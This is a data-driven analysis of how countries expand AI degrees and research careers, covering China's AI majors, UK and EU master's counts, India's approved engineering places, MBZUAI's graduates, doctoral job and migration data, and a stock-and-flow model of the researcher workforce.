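Private colleges can also file to open an AI major. They depend heavily on tuition, which gives them a strong reason to offer the subjects applicants want. An AI major is less expensive to start than one in a subject like medicine.

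### New schools with existing teachers

At least 90 of the 147 Double First-Class universities have set up schools or colleges of AI, according to a count by the financial news outlet Yicai that Zou cites. MyCOS, a Chinese education research institute, notes that these schools often combine existing programmes in computer science, big data and automation.

South China Normal University, one of the first 35 universities approved to offer an AI major, admitted its first AI students in 2019 and opened a School of AI in 2021. The computer science school still does most of the teaching for the major, and the two schools share staff. This is a sensible way to start, since computer scientists can teach much of an AI degree, but it means the new school added little teaching capacity.

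Changsha University of Science and Technology merged automation, robotics and AI into one school in January 2025. The school has 60 academic staff for 1,400 undergraduates and 280 graduate students, or 28 students per staff member. Its dean, Fan Shaosheng, says links with industry and frequent curriculum updates keep standards up. Even so, staff have little time to supervise each student's research.

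Another weakness, according to Caixin Global, is that many teachers have little experience in teaching the new subjects and have to update their own knowledge quickly. If 600 universities each needed just five AI specialists, they would have to find 3,000 in total while competing with technology companies for the same people. Provincial colleges probably struggle most, because they pay less and offer less research time.

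### Warnings and the official response

Fang Fuquan, the president of Capital Normal University, regards AI as a technology and not a science, and worries that universities will neglect mathematics, physics and the humanities in its favour. Jin Li, Fudan's president, thinks that training students for today's tools makes little sense when models change every few months. TechNews reports a concern that AI graduates may struggle to find work because so many universities are moving into the field.

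Jin's warning applies most to a degree built around current software, and much less to Beihang's mathematical degree. The worry about jobs applies most to graduates of weaker colleges, who will compete for the same posts with computer scientists from better-known universities.

Double degrees are one attempt to combine AI with a solid base in another subject. Harbin Engineering University's degree in mathematics and AI requires only 16 more credits than its mathematics degree, according to Guangming Daily's *专业相加，如何加出育人实效* (2026). Its designers say they rebuilt the whole curriculum so that, for example, students apply linear algebra directly to AI models. The extra 16 credits would not leave room for a full second degree unless this redesign removes a lot of repetition.

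The government has known for years that universities rush into fashionable subjects. According to an official explanation of the 2012 rules, reposted by Chongqing's human resources bureau, some universities put more effort into applying for majors than into building them. The same rules gave universities more freedom and required fewer approvals, which later made it easier for hundreds of them to open AI majors.

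The 2024 notice tightened the rules again. The ministry introduced the preliminary application partly to stop universities from chasing trends. Universities that fail a teaching evaluation or lack basic facilities cannot add majors until they fix the problem. New majors face yearly checks until their first students graduate. Graduates' employment will also count when the government assesses Double First-Class universities.

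Other official incentives work in the opposite direction. Provinces advertise the share of programmes they have changed. Heilongjiang reports 29.3 percent in 2024 and Zhejiang 31.4 percent. Caixin Global warns against using such numbers to judge administrators, and that seems right. A university under pressure to change its majors quickly will find AI an easy choice, because applicants like it, the state favours it, and a new AI programme needs no expert review in Beijing.

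### Graduates' jobs

Fan reported that 90 percent of Changsha's AI and automation graduates found jobs, above the university's average. The figure combines two majors, so automation graduates may account for much of it.

Beijing Jiaotong University reports a 97 percent employment rate for its school of mechanical, electronic and control engineering, and says that 70 percent of graduates go on to postgraduate study. Chinese employment rates usually include further study, so the two groups must overlap, and only about 27 percent would have gone straight into work. The high rate of postgraduate study is good for the supply of researchers, but the 97 percent figure is weak evidence of employers' demand for people with a bachelor's degree in AI. Both universities also have a reason to publish flattering numbers.

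Demand for AI skills is growing. Recruitment data in Guangming Daily's *AI浪潮下，毕业生如何锻造就业竞争力* (2026) show that in the first five months of 2026, the number of new AI jobs advertised to graduating students rose 47 percent, and the share of new graduate jobs involving AI reached 37.6 percent, up from 26.4 percent in 2025. Maimai, a career platform, reported an 8.7-fold rise in AI-related postings in January to April 2026 from a year earlier. The two growth figures are so far apart that they probably measure very different things, so neither is a safe basis for deciding how many AI students to admit.

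Many of these employers want graduates who combine AI skills with knowledge of their industry, rather than AI majors. Li Yang, who studies industry in the coastal city of Qingdao, told the newspaper that computer science graduates often don't understand manufacturing processes, while engineering graduates can't adjust AI models. Local universities are strong in marine science and chemistry but offer few programmes that combine either with AI. Zhu Derong, a dean at Luoyang Institute of Science and Technology in inland Henan, finds that manufacturers prefer mechanical engineers who can also use Python, machine vision and simulation tools.

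Chinese media often quote McKinsey's projection of a shortage of up to 4 million AI professionals by 2030. The projection is a poor argument for more AI majors, because many of those professionals would be engineers, accountants or doctors who can use AI in their own work. More than 16 percent of young people in China are unemployed, according to Yang, so a degree that doesn't match a job is a serious risk for the student.

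### Micro-majors

Universities can train students faster through micro-majors, sets of three to eight courses taken alongside a main degree, often in the evening or at weekends. In March 2025 the education ministry encouraged universities to create 1,000 of them. By May 2026, 1,433 universities had opened nearly 10,000, with about 300,000 students, Xinhua reports. These figures cover all subjects, including short-video production and drone technology, so far fewer students are studying AI.

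At China Agricultural University, students of veterinary medicine, plant protection and accounting learn to apply AI to their own fields. Yanshan University runs a six-course programme in industrial control, largely in its robotics laboratory. Engineers from partner companies teach more than half of the programme. Universities can change courses like these within months, without waiting for the ministry's yearly round.

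The results look promising but come from small groups. Of the 40 graduates in the first two classes of Anhui Polytechnic University's AI micro-major, 34 (85 percent) found work in a related field. Students who sign up for extra evening classes are probably more motivated than average, and some would have found such jobs anyway. In a China Youth Daily survey, just over 60 percent of people who had taken a micro-major said they had gained new professional skills, a modest result for a course designed to teach such skills.

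A micro-major's three to eight courses can teach a vet to use an image-recognition system but can't replace the mathematics and research training that doctoral programmes require. Zhang doesn't want micro-majors to replace full degrees either. Li Hongming, who runs admissions at Heilongjiang University, sees them partly as trials for new majors. That may be their most useful role in this system, because a university can find out whether students and employers want a subject before it commits to a major that will take about six years to produce a graduate.

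## AI degrees in Europe, India and the rest of the world

Nobody keeps a worldwide register of AI degrees. The nearest substitute is a count of programmes taught in English, which Stanford HAI published in the 2024 edition of its AI Index. The count used listings from Studyportals, whose websites covered more than 200,000 courses at over 3,750 institutions in 110 countries.

The count rose from about 880 programmes in 2017 to 2,520 in 2023. It grew by about a third in both 2018 and 2021, but by less than a tenth a year in 2022 and 2023. Some of the increase may come from Studyportals adding universities to its sites rather than from universities adding degrees. In 2023, 55 percent of the programmes were master's degrees (about 1,390), 40 percent bachelor's degrees (about 1,000) and 5 percent doctorates (about 130).

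| Country | AI programmes in English, 2022 | 2023 | Per million people, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 665 | 744 | 11 |
| United States | 630 | 667 | 2.0 |
| Canada | 87 | 89 | 2.2 |
| Australia | 83 | 84 | 3.2 |
| Germany | 52 | 80 | 1.0 |
| France | 60 | 69 | 1.0 |
| Netherlands | 55 | 59 | 3.3 |
| India | 44 | 45 | 0.03 |
| Ireland | 42 | 44 | 8.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 28 | 38 | 4.0 |
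| China | 38 | 32 | 0.02 |

The United Kingdom and the United States together had 56 percent of the total. Malta had the most programmes per inhabitant, but that was only 11 programmes for a population of about half a million. These figures predate most of the AI majors in the United States, and the 2026 edition has no comparable count.

### What English-language listings leave out

The undercount is clearest in China, which has 32 programmes in this count although more than 600 Chinese universities offer an AI major. Studyportals doesn't list these majors because the universities teach them in Chinese.

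Studyportals lists only 45 programmes in India, probably because the site serves students who are comparing universities across borders, and a college that recruits within its own state gains little from a listing. Language doesn't explain the low count, because Indian engineering colleges mostly teach in English. The count therefore favours countries that both teach in English and recruit heavily abroad, especially the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI adds that Studyportals covers British universities slightly better than American ones.

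A newer count, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers master's programmes up to the 2023–24 academic year.

| Master's programmes, 2023–24 | EU | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any AI content | 1,316 | about 1,220 | 1,787 |
| Share of all listed master's programmes | 9.4% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Specialised in AI | 567 | 521 | 561 |

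The British figure in the first row is an estimate based on the percentages the Centre publishes. The EU total has grown by two-thirds since 2019–20, when it was 794.

This count is newer but not independent, since it also starts from Studyportals. The same percentages imply that the database held about 20,200 British master's programmes in all subjects and only 14,000 from the 27 EU countries, which have more than six times as many people. The EU surely doesn't have fewer master's programmes than Britain. The Joint Research Centre acknowledges that it misses programmes in national languages, but assumes that the ones it finds are representative. That assumption may be reasonable for studying what programmes teach, but not for counting how many each country has.

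The Centre also defines "specialised" loosely. It searches programme descriptions for keywords and counts a programme as specialised if even one appears in the title or short description. The keywords include "robotics" and "control theory", so a conventional control engineering degree could qualify. A programme with only one or two keywords further into its description, such as a biomedicine degree with a single AI course, counts as "broad".

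The dataset from *Academic offer of advanced digital technologies* (Papazoglou, Torrecillas Jódar and colleagues, 2026) ends with 2023–24 and, according to its catalogue entry, will not be updated. Anyone who wants a current international figure has to build it from national sources.

### Europe's master's degrees

Germany had the most English-language AI programmes in the EU in 2023, and their number grew 54 percent in a year, the fastest growth among the 15 leading countries. France, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain (43), Italy (40) and Sweden (37) followed. Counting only English-language programmes probably exaggerates the share of master's degrees in most of these countries, because universities there often teach master's students in English but bachelor's students in the national language.

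British data don't have this problem, and master's degrees dominate there too. EngineeringUK's *Engineering & Technology in Higher Education* (2026) counts 5,710 students who started an AI course in 2023–24, of whom 4,690 (82 percent) were postgraduates and 965 were starting a first degree. Postgraduate entry had more than tripled from 1,415 in 2019–20, while first-degree entry had grown from 525.

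Total enrolment reached 10,825 in 2024–25, up 19 percent in a year, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flexibility needed’ to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars* (2026). International students made up 56 percent, one of the highest shares of any subject. The University of Hull had the most students, 770, compared with 460 at Edinburgh, one of the oldest centres of AI research in Europe. Simon Sweeney, a professor at the University of York, said that universities in need of fee income pitch such courses to overseas students, while British applicants may trust mathematics or computer science more. If that is right, British AI master's programmes face the same visa and job-market risks as American computing programmes.

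Longer trends are less reliable because changes to the official subject codes distort comparisons over the decade, according to *What a decade of student enrolment data reveals* (2026), by the British higher-education think tank HEPI. HEPI prefers the period from 2020–21 to 2024–25, when AI enrolment grew 86 percent and computer science enrolment grew 24 percent. The retailer Currys counted 29 universities with AI students in 2017–18 and 84 in 2022–23, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *How “AI takeover” is influencing student career paths*, but the subject code for AI changed between those years.

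Few UK students take undergraduate AI degrees, but the number is growing. *Demand for UK computing degrees in 2025*, a report from BCS, the professional body for computing, shows that universities accepted 1,165 UK students onto these courses in 2025, up 42 percent from 820. Acceptances to computer science fell by 1,670 over the same year, so AI's gain of 345 was equal to only about a fifth of that loss. Acceptances to information technology more than doubled, from 700 to 1,620, which looks more like universities reclassifying courses than a sudden change in student preferences.

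An AI degree has so far made little difference to British graduates' employment. EngineeringUK reports that 75.7 percent of AI graduates who finished in 2022–23 had a job 15 months later, compared with 74.7 percent of all engineering and technology graduates. Unemployment was 8.6 percent among the AI graduates and 9.1 percent in the wider group. Of the AI graduates with jobs, 57.4 percent worked in engineering or technology, slightly below the average for the wider group. There were only a few hundred AI graduates, and they chose their degree before ChatGPT was released.

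### Public money for European places

Tuition fees pay for most British master's places, but the government funds many doctoral ones through centres for doctoral training. A centre admits a group of students each year and normally covers their fees and living costs for about four years. The 16 AI centres announced in 2018–19 were meant to train around 1,000 students, admitted over five years. That is about 200 a year, a substantial addition in a country that awarded 1,060 informatics doctorates in 2022. In 2023 the government announced another £117 million for 12 centres.

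The EU has mostly paid universities to develop courses. MAI4CAREU, an EU co-funded project, brought together four universities, a research centre and four small technology companies. The Cypriot site EOC lists its courses as master's degrees in AI at the University of Cyprus and the University of Bologna, and AI specialisations within existing degrees at Ruse in Bulgaria and Dresden in Germany. A redesigned master's produces more graduates only if more people enrol, whereas a British doctoral centre adds funded places directly.

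### How India approves places

India has better administrative records than its 45 listed programmes suggest, because most engineering colleges need permission for each course. The national regulator, the All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE), approves technical courses from diplomas to postgraduate degrees, according to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The council sets an "approved intake", the maximum number of students a college may admit to a course each year. State authorities then allocate most of these places through entrance exams and several rounds of admissions, but many places stay empty.

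*Technical seats*, by the Indian education charity Avanti Fellows, shows that India's undergraduate engineering places peaked at 1.71 million in 2014–15 and that half were empty in 2016–17. Because so many places were unfilled, India's technical education council announced a freeze on new engineering colleges and courses in 2019. The freeze exempted "emerging areas" such as AI, data science and robotics, according to the education news site Careers360.

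That exception gave colleges a strong reason to expand in AI, whether or not they had the staff, because they couldn't open a new civil engineering course. ThePrint reported that 142 of 172 applications for new institutions succeeded in one approval round under the freeze. Eighty of the 142 were management schools, so at most 62 taught engineering or computer applications, but officials said the new colleges had qualified by offering the new disciplines.

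The council considered full degrees in AI, data science, the internet of things, blockchain and cyber security, and decided that only AI and data science justified a Bachelor of Technology (BTech) of their own, The Hindu reported. Before 2020, colleges taught AI as a specialisation within computer science, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Many still do, under names like "computer science and engineering (AI and machine learning)".

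The council lifted the freeze on new colleges in 2023. By 2024–25 India had 1.49 million BTech places, 16 percent more than four years earlier, and places in computing, AI, data science and related fields had grown by over 50 percent, according to Etemaad Daily's *India's AI workforce demand to cross 1 million mark by 2026*. The BTech total was still 13 percent below its 2014–15 peak, so the growth has largely replaced places that India once had in other branches of engineering.

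India's BTech places are concentrated in the south. India Education Diary's *AICTE Data Reveals Surge in BTech Seats for 2024-25* lists 308,686 in Tamil Nadu, 183,532 in Andhra Pradesh and 145,557 in Telangana. These three states have 43 percent of the country's BTech places and about 12 percent of its population.

India's national figures combine AI with the rest of computing, but the western state of Maharashtra reports AI-related places separately, in a category that includes machine learning and data science. Approved places in this category rose from 7,426 to 19,665 in four years, according to the Marathi news site Pudhari News (2026). This one state's total is about the same as the low end of the estimate for new students in AI majors across China, which is 18,000 to 48,000 a year.

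### Filled places, teachers and jobs

The share of India's engineering places that were filled rose from 54 percent in 2020–21 to 75 percent in 2024–25, according to the council's data in *BTech Courses* (Sachdeva, 2025). Rates ranged from 76 percent in Andhra Pradesh to 94 percent in Odisha. These percentages seem to cover diplomas as well as degrees, because Andhra Pradesh's enrolment of 213,724 is higher than its number of BTech places. For 2026–27, Maharashtra filled 86 percent of its engineering places, with 181,927 filled and 29,042 vacant, according to *Maharashtra Engineering Admissions Rise By 15,181 As 1.82 Lakh Students Secure Seats* (Jachak, 2026).

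AI places are probably fuller than average. In Andhra Pradesh, the AI and machine learning branch of computer science overtook the core branch in demand this year, the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026) reports. Sachdeva (2024), in *Sharp rise in computer science, AI seats leaves lakhs vacant*, found that the new places were drawing students away from other branches of engineering and leaving those courses empty. Many AI students would therefore have studied subjects like mechanical or civil engineering if the new places didn't exist, so they add to the number of students in computing. In the American and British figures, by contrast, much of the growth in AI looks like a move out of computer science.

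Colleges can add student places more easily than they can hire teachers. Tamil Nadu approved 13,393 extra places in 2025, mostly in AI, data science and computer science, amid concern about a shortage of teachers (Lavanya R, 2025, *TNEA 2025 Admissions*). If colleges fill those places with new students each year, teach them for four years and employ one teacher for every 20 students, they will eventually need about 2,700 more teachers in that state alone.

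The council is responding by retraining existing staff. It published a model curriculum for AI and data science in 2021, and this year it launched 41 six-month certificate programmes in AI and related subjects for teachers from other disciplines, Careers360 reports. Each carries 18 credits, roughly one semester of study. A mechanical engineering lecturer who is strong in mathematics could learn enough in that time to teach an introductory machine learning course, but not enough to supervise research in the field.

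There is little evidence on graduates' jobs. Partha Pratim Roy, a physics professor who also teaches engineers at Jadavpur University in Kolkata, predicted in October 2025 that computer science jobs would disappear within two or three years, but his forecast was not based on data about AI graduates. The first BTech students in AI and data science started around 2020 and graduated around 2024, so useful employment records would cover only two or three years. Any analysis would also need to separate graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology from those of the private colleges where most of the growth has taken place.

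Doctoral numbers are a clearer weakness. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, according to a report by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, as summarised in TelecomLive's *India must boost AI education or risk falling behind, warns NITI Aayog*. The report also found that most AI degree programmes are in a handful of leading institutions. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly 20,000 places in Maharashtra, unless the report counted only separate AI departments and not the AI branches of computer science.

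The Indian government aims to support 500 PhD fellows, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI, according to *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities* (Bose, 2025). The undergraduate figure is tiny compared with the number of places colleges have opened, but the PhD fellowships matter more because 500 is at least a full year of the country's current output of AI PhDs.

### The United Arab Emirates' AI university

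Abu Dhabi built a university solely for AI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which admitted its first students in January 2021. It opened as a graduate school and hired most of its professors from abroad. The government paid its students' tuition and gave them a stipend. MBZUAI added a bachelor's degree in 2025.

| Graduating class | Master's | Doctorates | Emirati graduates |
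|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95 | about 3 | not reported |
| 2025 | 91 | 13 | 20 |
| 2026 | 129 | 11 | 30 |

The 2024 master's figure is from AAP's *Top 20 AI university graduates first Ph.D. cohort* (2024). The number of doctorates that year is derived from the total of 16 doctoral alumni that MBZUAI reported in May 2025. The 2025 figures are from Alzaabi in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, and the 2026 figures are from MBZUAI's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026).

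The university had its first doctoral graduates a little over three years after opening, about as fast as a doctorate can be completed. Most countries would struggle to copy this. Recruiting established professors and foreign students is years faster than training them at home, but it takes them from other universities, so capacity grows less worldwide than in Abu Dhabi.

Nearly 80 percent of graduates stay in the UAE to work in their first year, according to the university. If that holds for the 2026 class, about 112 of the 140 will stay, including at least 82 or so of the 110 foreigners. The university therefore serves partly to bring foreign AI specialists into the UAE's workforce. Employers of the newest graduates include the state oil company ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi AI company Presight, Meta, Tesla and Bloomberg. Other graduates have research placements at American universities such as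 Carnegie Mellon. The announcement doesn't give the number of graduates at each employer. It also gives no costs, so we can't calculate how much Abu Dhabi spends for each specialist who stays.

### Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia

Malaysia, with 39 programmes in 2023, is the only country from these three regions among the 15 leaders in the English-language count. It has many private universities that teach in English and recruit students abroad, which is the kind of university Studyportals lists. Indonesia and Vietnam teach mainly in their own languages, so their absence from the leaders is weak evidence of what they offer.

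Searches of English-language listings are also likely to miss AI degrees in Latin America, where universities teach in Spanish or Portuguese. The Federal University of Goiás, for example, opened Brazil's first bachelor's degree in AI in 2020. Brazil produces the second-highest number of ICT bachelor's graduates in the OECD data, so it has plenty of departments that could teach AI. The Joint Research Centre's count covers only the EU and six other rich countries, so it leaves out Latin America, Africa and Asia.

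Even basic figures are missing for much of Africa. The OECD series omits most of the continent, and Stanford HAI calls for standardised data collection to fill the gap. Language explains less of the gap than it does elsewhere, since universities in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana teach in English. Some of the apparent shortage of AI degrees is probably real, because a country with few computing doctorates has few people who could teach them.

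Countries can get round that shortage by sharing programmes. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a network of postgraduate centres in several countries, launched the African Master's in Machine Intelligence in Rwanda in 2018 with funding from Google and Facebook. The one-year programme brought in students from across the continent and lecturers from universities and companies abroad. A shared master's can serve countries that couldn't staff their own, but this one has only dozens of students in each class, and Africa has about 1.5 billion people.

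National registers could show whether a country has few AI programmes or whether the international counts have missed them. Brazil's education ministry keeps a public list of authorised degree courses, with the number of places in each. Searching it for the Portuguese term for AI would give a better answer for Brazil than any of the international counts. Where a government keeps no such list, a low count leaves the true number unknown.

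### Programmes, places and graduates compared

The three measures give very different pictures of the same countries. All figures in the table are per million inhabitants.

| | Programmes in English, 2023 | Places or new students a year | Graduates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 | 84 | 60–70 (estimate) |
| United States | 2.0 | – | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.0 | – | 13 (MBZUAI only) |
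| India | 0.03 | about 95 (estimate) | – |
| Maharashtra | – | 155 | at most 58 |
| China | 0.02 | 13–34 (estimate) | – |

The British graduate estimate assumes that about nine in ten postgraduates and eight in ten undergraduates finish. The American figure is the number of awards under the federal AI code in 2024. The Indian estimate assumes that about 9 percent of all 1.49 million BTech places are AI-related, the same share as among engineering places in Maharashtra. The share may well be higher in southern states and lower in poorer northern ones. Maharashtra's graduate figure is an upper limit, because students who finish a four-year degree in 2026 entered when the state had only 7,426 AI-related places.

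The number of programmes is by far the most uneven measure. Britain has about 350 times as many per inhabitant as India, yet India has slightly more places per inhabitant than Britain has new students. If only three-quarters of India's places were filled, it would have about 70 new students per million inhabitants, still close to Britain's 84. Nearly all of the 350-fold gap comes from which courses Studyportals lists and how large they are. A single Indian course can take 60 or more students a year, while Britain had 744 listed programmes and only 9,105 AI students in 2023–24, or about 12 per programme.

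Britain has about 13 times as many graduates from AI degrees as the United States. The United States ranks lowest mainly because its universities teach most of their AI within computer science degrees.

The gap in doctorates is harder to dismiss. MBZUAI awarded 11 in 2026, about one per million inhabitants of the UAE. The US and Canadian departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded 545 in AI in 2023–24, about 1.5 per million. India's total of fewer than 500 is at most 0.35 per million, less than a quarter of the North American rate, even though India offers about as many AI places per inhabitant as Britain.

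## From a degree to a career in AI research

More AI graduates don't automatically mean more AI researchers. Most people with a computing degree never work in research, some researchers leave the field every year, and others move abroad. A simple equation keeps track of all this for one country:

R(t + 1) = R(t) − L(t) + G(t) + M(t)

R(t) is the number of researchers at the start of year t. During the year, L people leave research, G graduates enter it, and M is net migration (arrivals minus departures). If a country starts a year with 10,000 researchers, 500 leave research, 600 graduates enter it and net migration is 50, the country will start the next year with 10,150.

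It is hard to decide who counts as a researcher. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, and reports 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Zeki includes people in companies and universities who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. The group is so large that "top" overstates how selective it is. North American departments awarded 545 AI doctorates in 2023–24, and at that rate they would take about 400 years to produce as many people as Zeki counts in the United States. Many of those people must have trained in other subjects or other countries, or do work closer to software development. But Zeki's is the only large count that also covers education and migration, so it is the best available starting point for the equation.

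### First jobs of new PhDs

Stanford HAI's figures for new AI PhDs come from the Taulbee Survey and cover people who took jobs in the United States or Canada.

| Sector | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 362 | 388 | 442 |

Stanford HAI gives two figures for the share of graduates who went into industry in 2024, 65 percent in the text and 62.75 percent in a chart. Both count the same 288 people. The 65 percent is a share of the 442 graduates in the table, and the 62.75 percent is a share of about 459, a total that also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Academia's share of the larger total was 31.59 percent.

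The number of new AI PhDs going into industry has stayed flat since 2022, but industry's share fell from 77 to 65 percent because 66 of the 80 additional graduates went to academia. The report's highlights mistakenly describe the share as flat. Its fall doesn't show that companies lost interest in hiring new PhDs.

Newer data suggest that even the fall in industry's share may be temporary. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments, 63.1 percent of new US computing PhDs with known jobs went into industry in 2022, 60.0 percent in 2023, 54.8 percent in 2024 and 61.4 percent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. These figures cover all computing specialties, but if AI PhDs followed the same pattern, industry's share of them would have risen to about 72 percent in 2025, undoing more than half of the earlier decline.

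The industry category includes both research jobs, such as designing new training methods, and other jobs, such as writing trading software. An academic job may be a teaching post or a temporary postdoctoral position, and many postdocs later move to companies. G is therefore smaller than the number of new doctorates, though these surveys can't show by how much.

The choice between the two sectors also affects later supply, because graduates who become professors go on to train more researchers.

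### Staying after graduation

Most people who earn a computing doctorate in the United States take their first job there. In 2025, 1,368 of the 1,472 graduates whose location was known, or 92.9 percent, did so. (The Computing Research Association gives 93.5 percent in its text, which doesn't match its own table.) Another 23 went to China, 20 to EU countries, 12 to Canada, four to India and 45 elsewhere.

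Departments didn't know where another 621 graduates had gone. The share of all graduates who stayed in the country could therefore be anywhere from 65 percent, if all 621 left, to 95 percent, if none did. It is probably below 93 percent, because departments are more likely to lose touch with graduates who move abroad.

Most international graduates stay at first. About 64 percent of new doctorates go to nonresident students, which would be roughly 940 of the 1,472. Even if all 104 people who left were nonresidents, 89 percent of nonresidents would still have taken a first job in the United States. They can work on temporary permission for up to three years, so the figure is a poor guide to where they will be in 2030.

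Canada keeps far fewer of its graduates. Of 73 new Canadian PhDs with a known location, 36 stayed in Canada and 21 went to the United States. These numbers are small, and departments didn't know the location of almost half the graduates. But if the pattern holds, Canada could fund many more doctoral places and see much of the benefit go to the United States.

### What fell by 89 percent

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the latest year. Its *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives the same 89 percent figure for "AI scholars."

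The 89 percent fall since 2017 is almost certainly a fall in net migration. The report measures mobility as arrivals minus departures and gives a US value of 324.6 at the 2022 peak and 26.0 in 2025. An 89 percent fall to 26.0 would put the 2017 value at about 236.

Net migration can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 500 researchers arrived each month in 2017 and 264 left, for a net gain of 236. If departures stayed the same and arrivals fell to 290, the net gain would be 26. Arrivals would have fallen 42 percent and net migration 89 percent. Stanford HAI reports in its policy chapter that departures have also been falling, so arrivals must have fallen more steeply than in this example. If departures had halved to 132, the same net gain of 26 would mean 158 arrivals, a fall of 68 percent.

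The numbers of people are also small. The chart gives a 12-month rolling average for each of 21 countries. Every 2025 value is a multiple of one-twelfth, as expected if the chart averages 12 monthly head counts. The US figure of 26.0 is therefore a net gain of about 312 people in a year, compared with nearly 3,900 at the peak. The United Kingdom had the next largest gain, about 62. India lost about 203 and Canada 85.

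Some of the countries gained a total of 502 people, and the others lost 498. Such a close match would be a strange coincidence unless Zeki records moves only among these 21 countries, which don't include China, Iran, Pakistan or Russia. The count probably misses researchers who move between Beijing and Boston. It may also miss foreign students who publish their first paper while already at an American university.

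The 80 percent fall in the latest year will probably shrink as later data come in. Zeki relies on public career profiles and assumes that people stay in their last recorded country until their profile changes, so it misses anyone who moved in mid-2025 and hasn't updated theirs. Taking a 12-month average smooths the series but doesn't restore the missing moves. Some of the decline is surely real, given the visa problems that have also reduced student numbers.

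### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in early 2025 with models close to the best American ones. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, examines the careers of the 223 people listed on DeepSeek's first five research papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, according to Stanford HAI's policy summary, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. Only 24 percent had any US affiliation, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the country.

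Johnston and Zegart repeated the exercise in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford, after DeepSeek published two more major papers.

| DeepSeek's authors | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Whole recorded career in China, of those with known affiliations | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

The 53.5 percent is 145 of the 271 people with a known affiliation. The affiliations of the other 85 authors are unknown, so the share for all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. Ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had also spent their whole careers in China. That is strong evidence that Chinese universities and companies can train researchers to the highest level. It is much weaker evidence about the hundreds of new AI majors at ordinary Chinese colleges, since one company can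 hire from among the best graduates.

The 80 authors with a US affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations. Time in the United States may have made them better researchers, or the strongest researchers may have been the ones who went.

Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors had ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The sample can't support this as a general claim, because everyone in it worked on a paper for a Chinese company and so was likely to live in China. A Chinese student who earned a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google would not appear in the data. The Taulbee figures, which cover graduates regardless of employer, show only 23 new US computing PhDs known to have gone to China in 2025.

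### Research careers without a doctorate

A doctorate is the most common qualification among the American authors and inventors in Zeki's data, but most of them don't have one. The table compares their education with the number of people who graduated in AI software-related fields in 2024.

| Education | Share of US authors and inventors | People | US graduates in 2024 | People per graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
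| Doctorate | 42.0% | 92,600 | 6,030 | 15 |
| Master's | 34.3% | 75,600 | 94,920 | 0.8 |
| Bachelor's | 12.5% | 27,600 | 120,950 | 0.2 |

Relative to the number of graduates at each level, people with doctorates are nearly 70 times as common in this group as people with only a bachelor's degree. Large corrections would not close this gap, although the comparison is rough because many of these people trained abroad or in other subjects, and the number of master's graduates has grown too recently to show up fully among people already at work.

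The mix of degrees differs a lot between countries. About half of the authors and inventors in the United Kingdom and Australia are in the doctorate category, compared with 19 percent in India, where 34 percent have only a bachelor's degree. Zeki classifies people by the degree they pursued, so the doctorate category may include current doctoral students and some people who dropped out.

None of this shows how many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind lack a doctorate, and there seems to be no published breakdown of their research staff by degree. Zeki's group is much broader than these companies' research staff, so the proportion with doctorates could be well above 42 percent in the most selective research teams.

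A doctorate is evidence to an employer that someone can choose a problem, work on it for years and produce a result other experts accept. People without one have to show this in another way, for example with a published paper, widely used open-source code or a careful replication of someone else's result. Many start as research engineers, who build and run experiments, and take on more of the research design over time. Another route is a fellowship such as MATS, a programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for several months. Neither Stanford HAI nor the Computing Research Association publishes a yearly count of people entering AI safety, so that field can't be treated separately in the equation.

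### More degrees, more doctoral places or more migration

These figures are enough to compare three ways of increasing the number of American AI researchers. The calculation uses Zeki's wide definition and makes five assumptions:

1. Five percent of researchers leave the field each year, about 11,000 people, and without any change in policy the same number of graduates replace them.
2. To replace the leavers at each level of education, about 1 percent of bachelor's graduates, 4 percent of master's graduates and 75 percent of doctoral graduates in AI software-related fields must enter research.
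3. The roughly 100 AI majors will produce 30 graduates each, or 3,000 a year. Doubling them adds another 3,000, but half of those would otherwise have earned a computer science degree and been just as likely to enter research.
4. One in five bachelor's graduates takes a master's degree. The number of doctoral places doesn't change unless someone funds more, so extra applicants only displace others.
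5. Seventy percent of doctoral students finish, and they take six years.

The last two rows of the table show the results of larger changes. The final column accounts for the 5 percent of new researchers who leave each year.

| Change | Extra researchers a year | First effect | Extra researchers after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the number of AI bachelor's degrees | 27 | Year 4 | 145 |
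| Admit 500 more doctoral students a year | 260 | Year 6 | 1,190 |
| Double net migration, from 312 to 624 | 312 | Year 1 | 2,500 |
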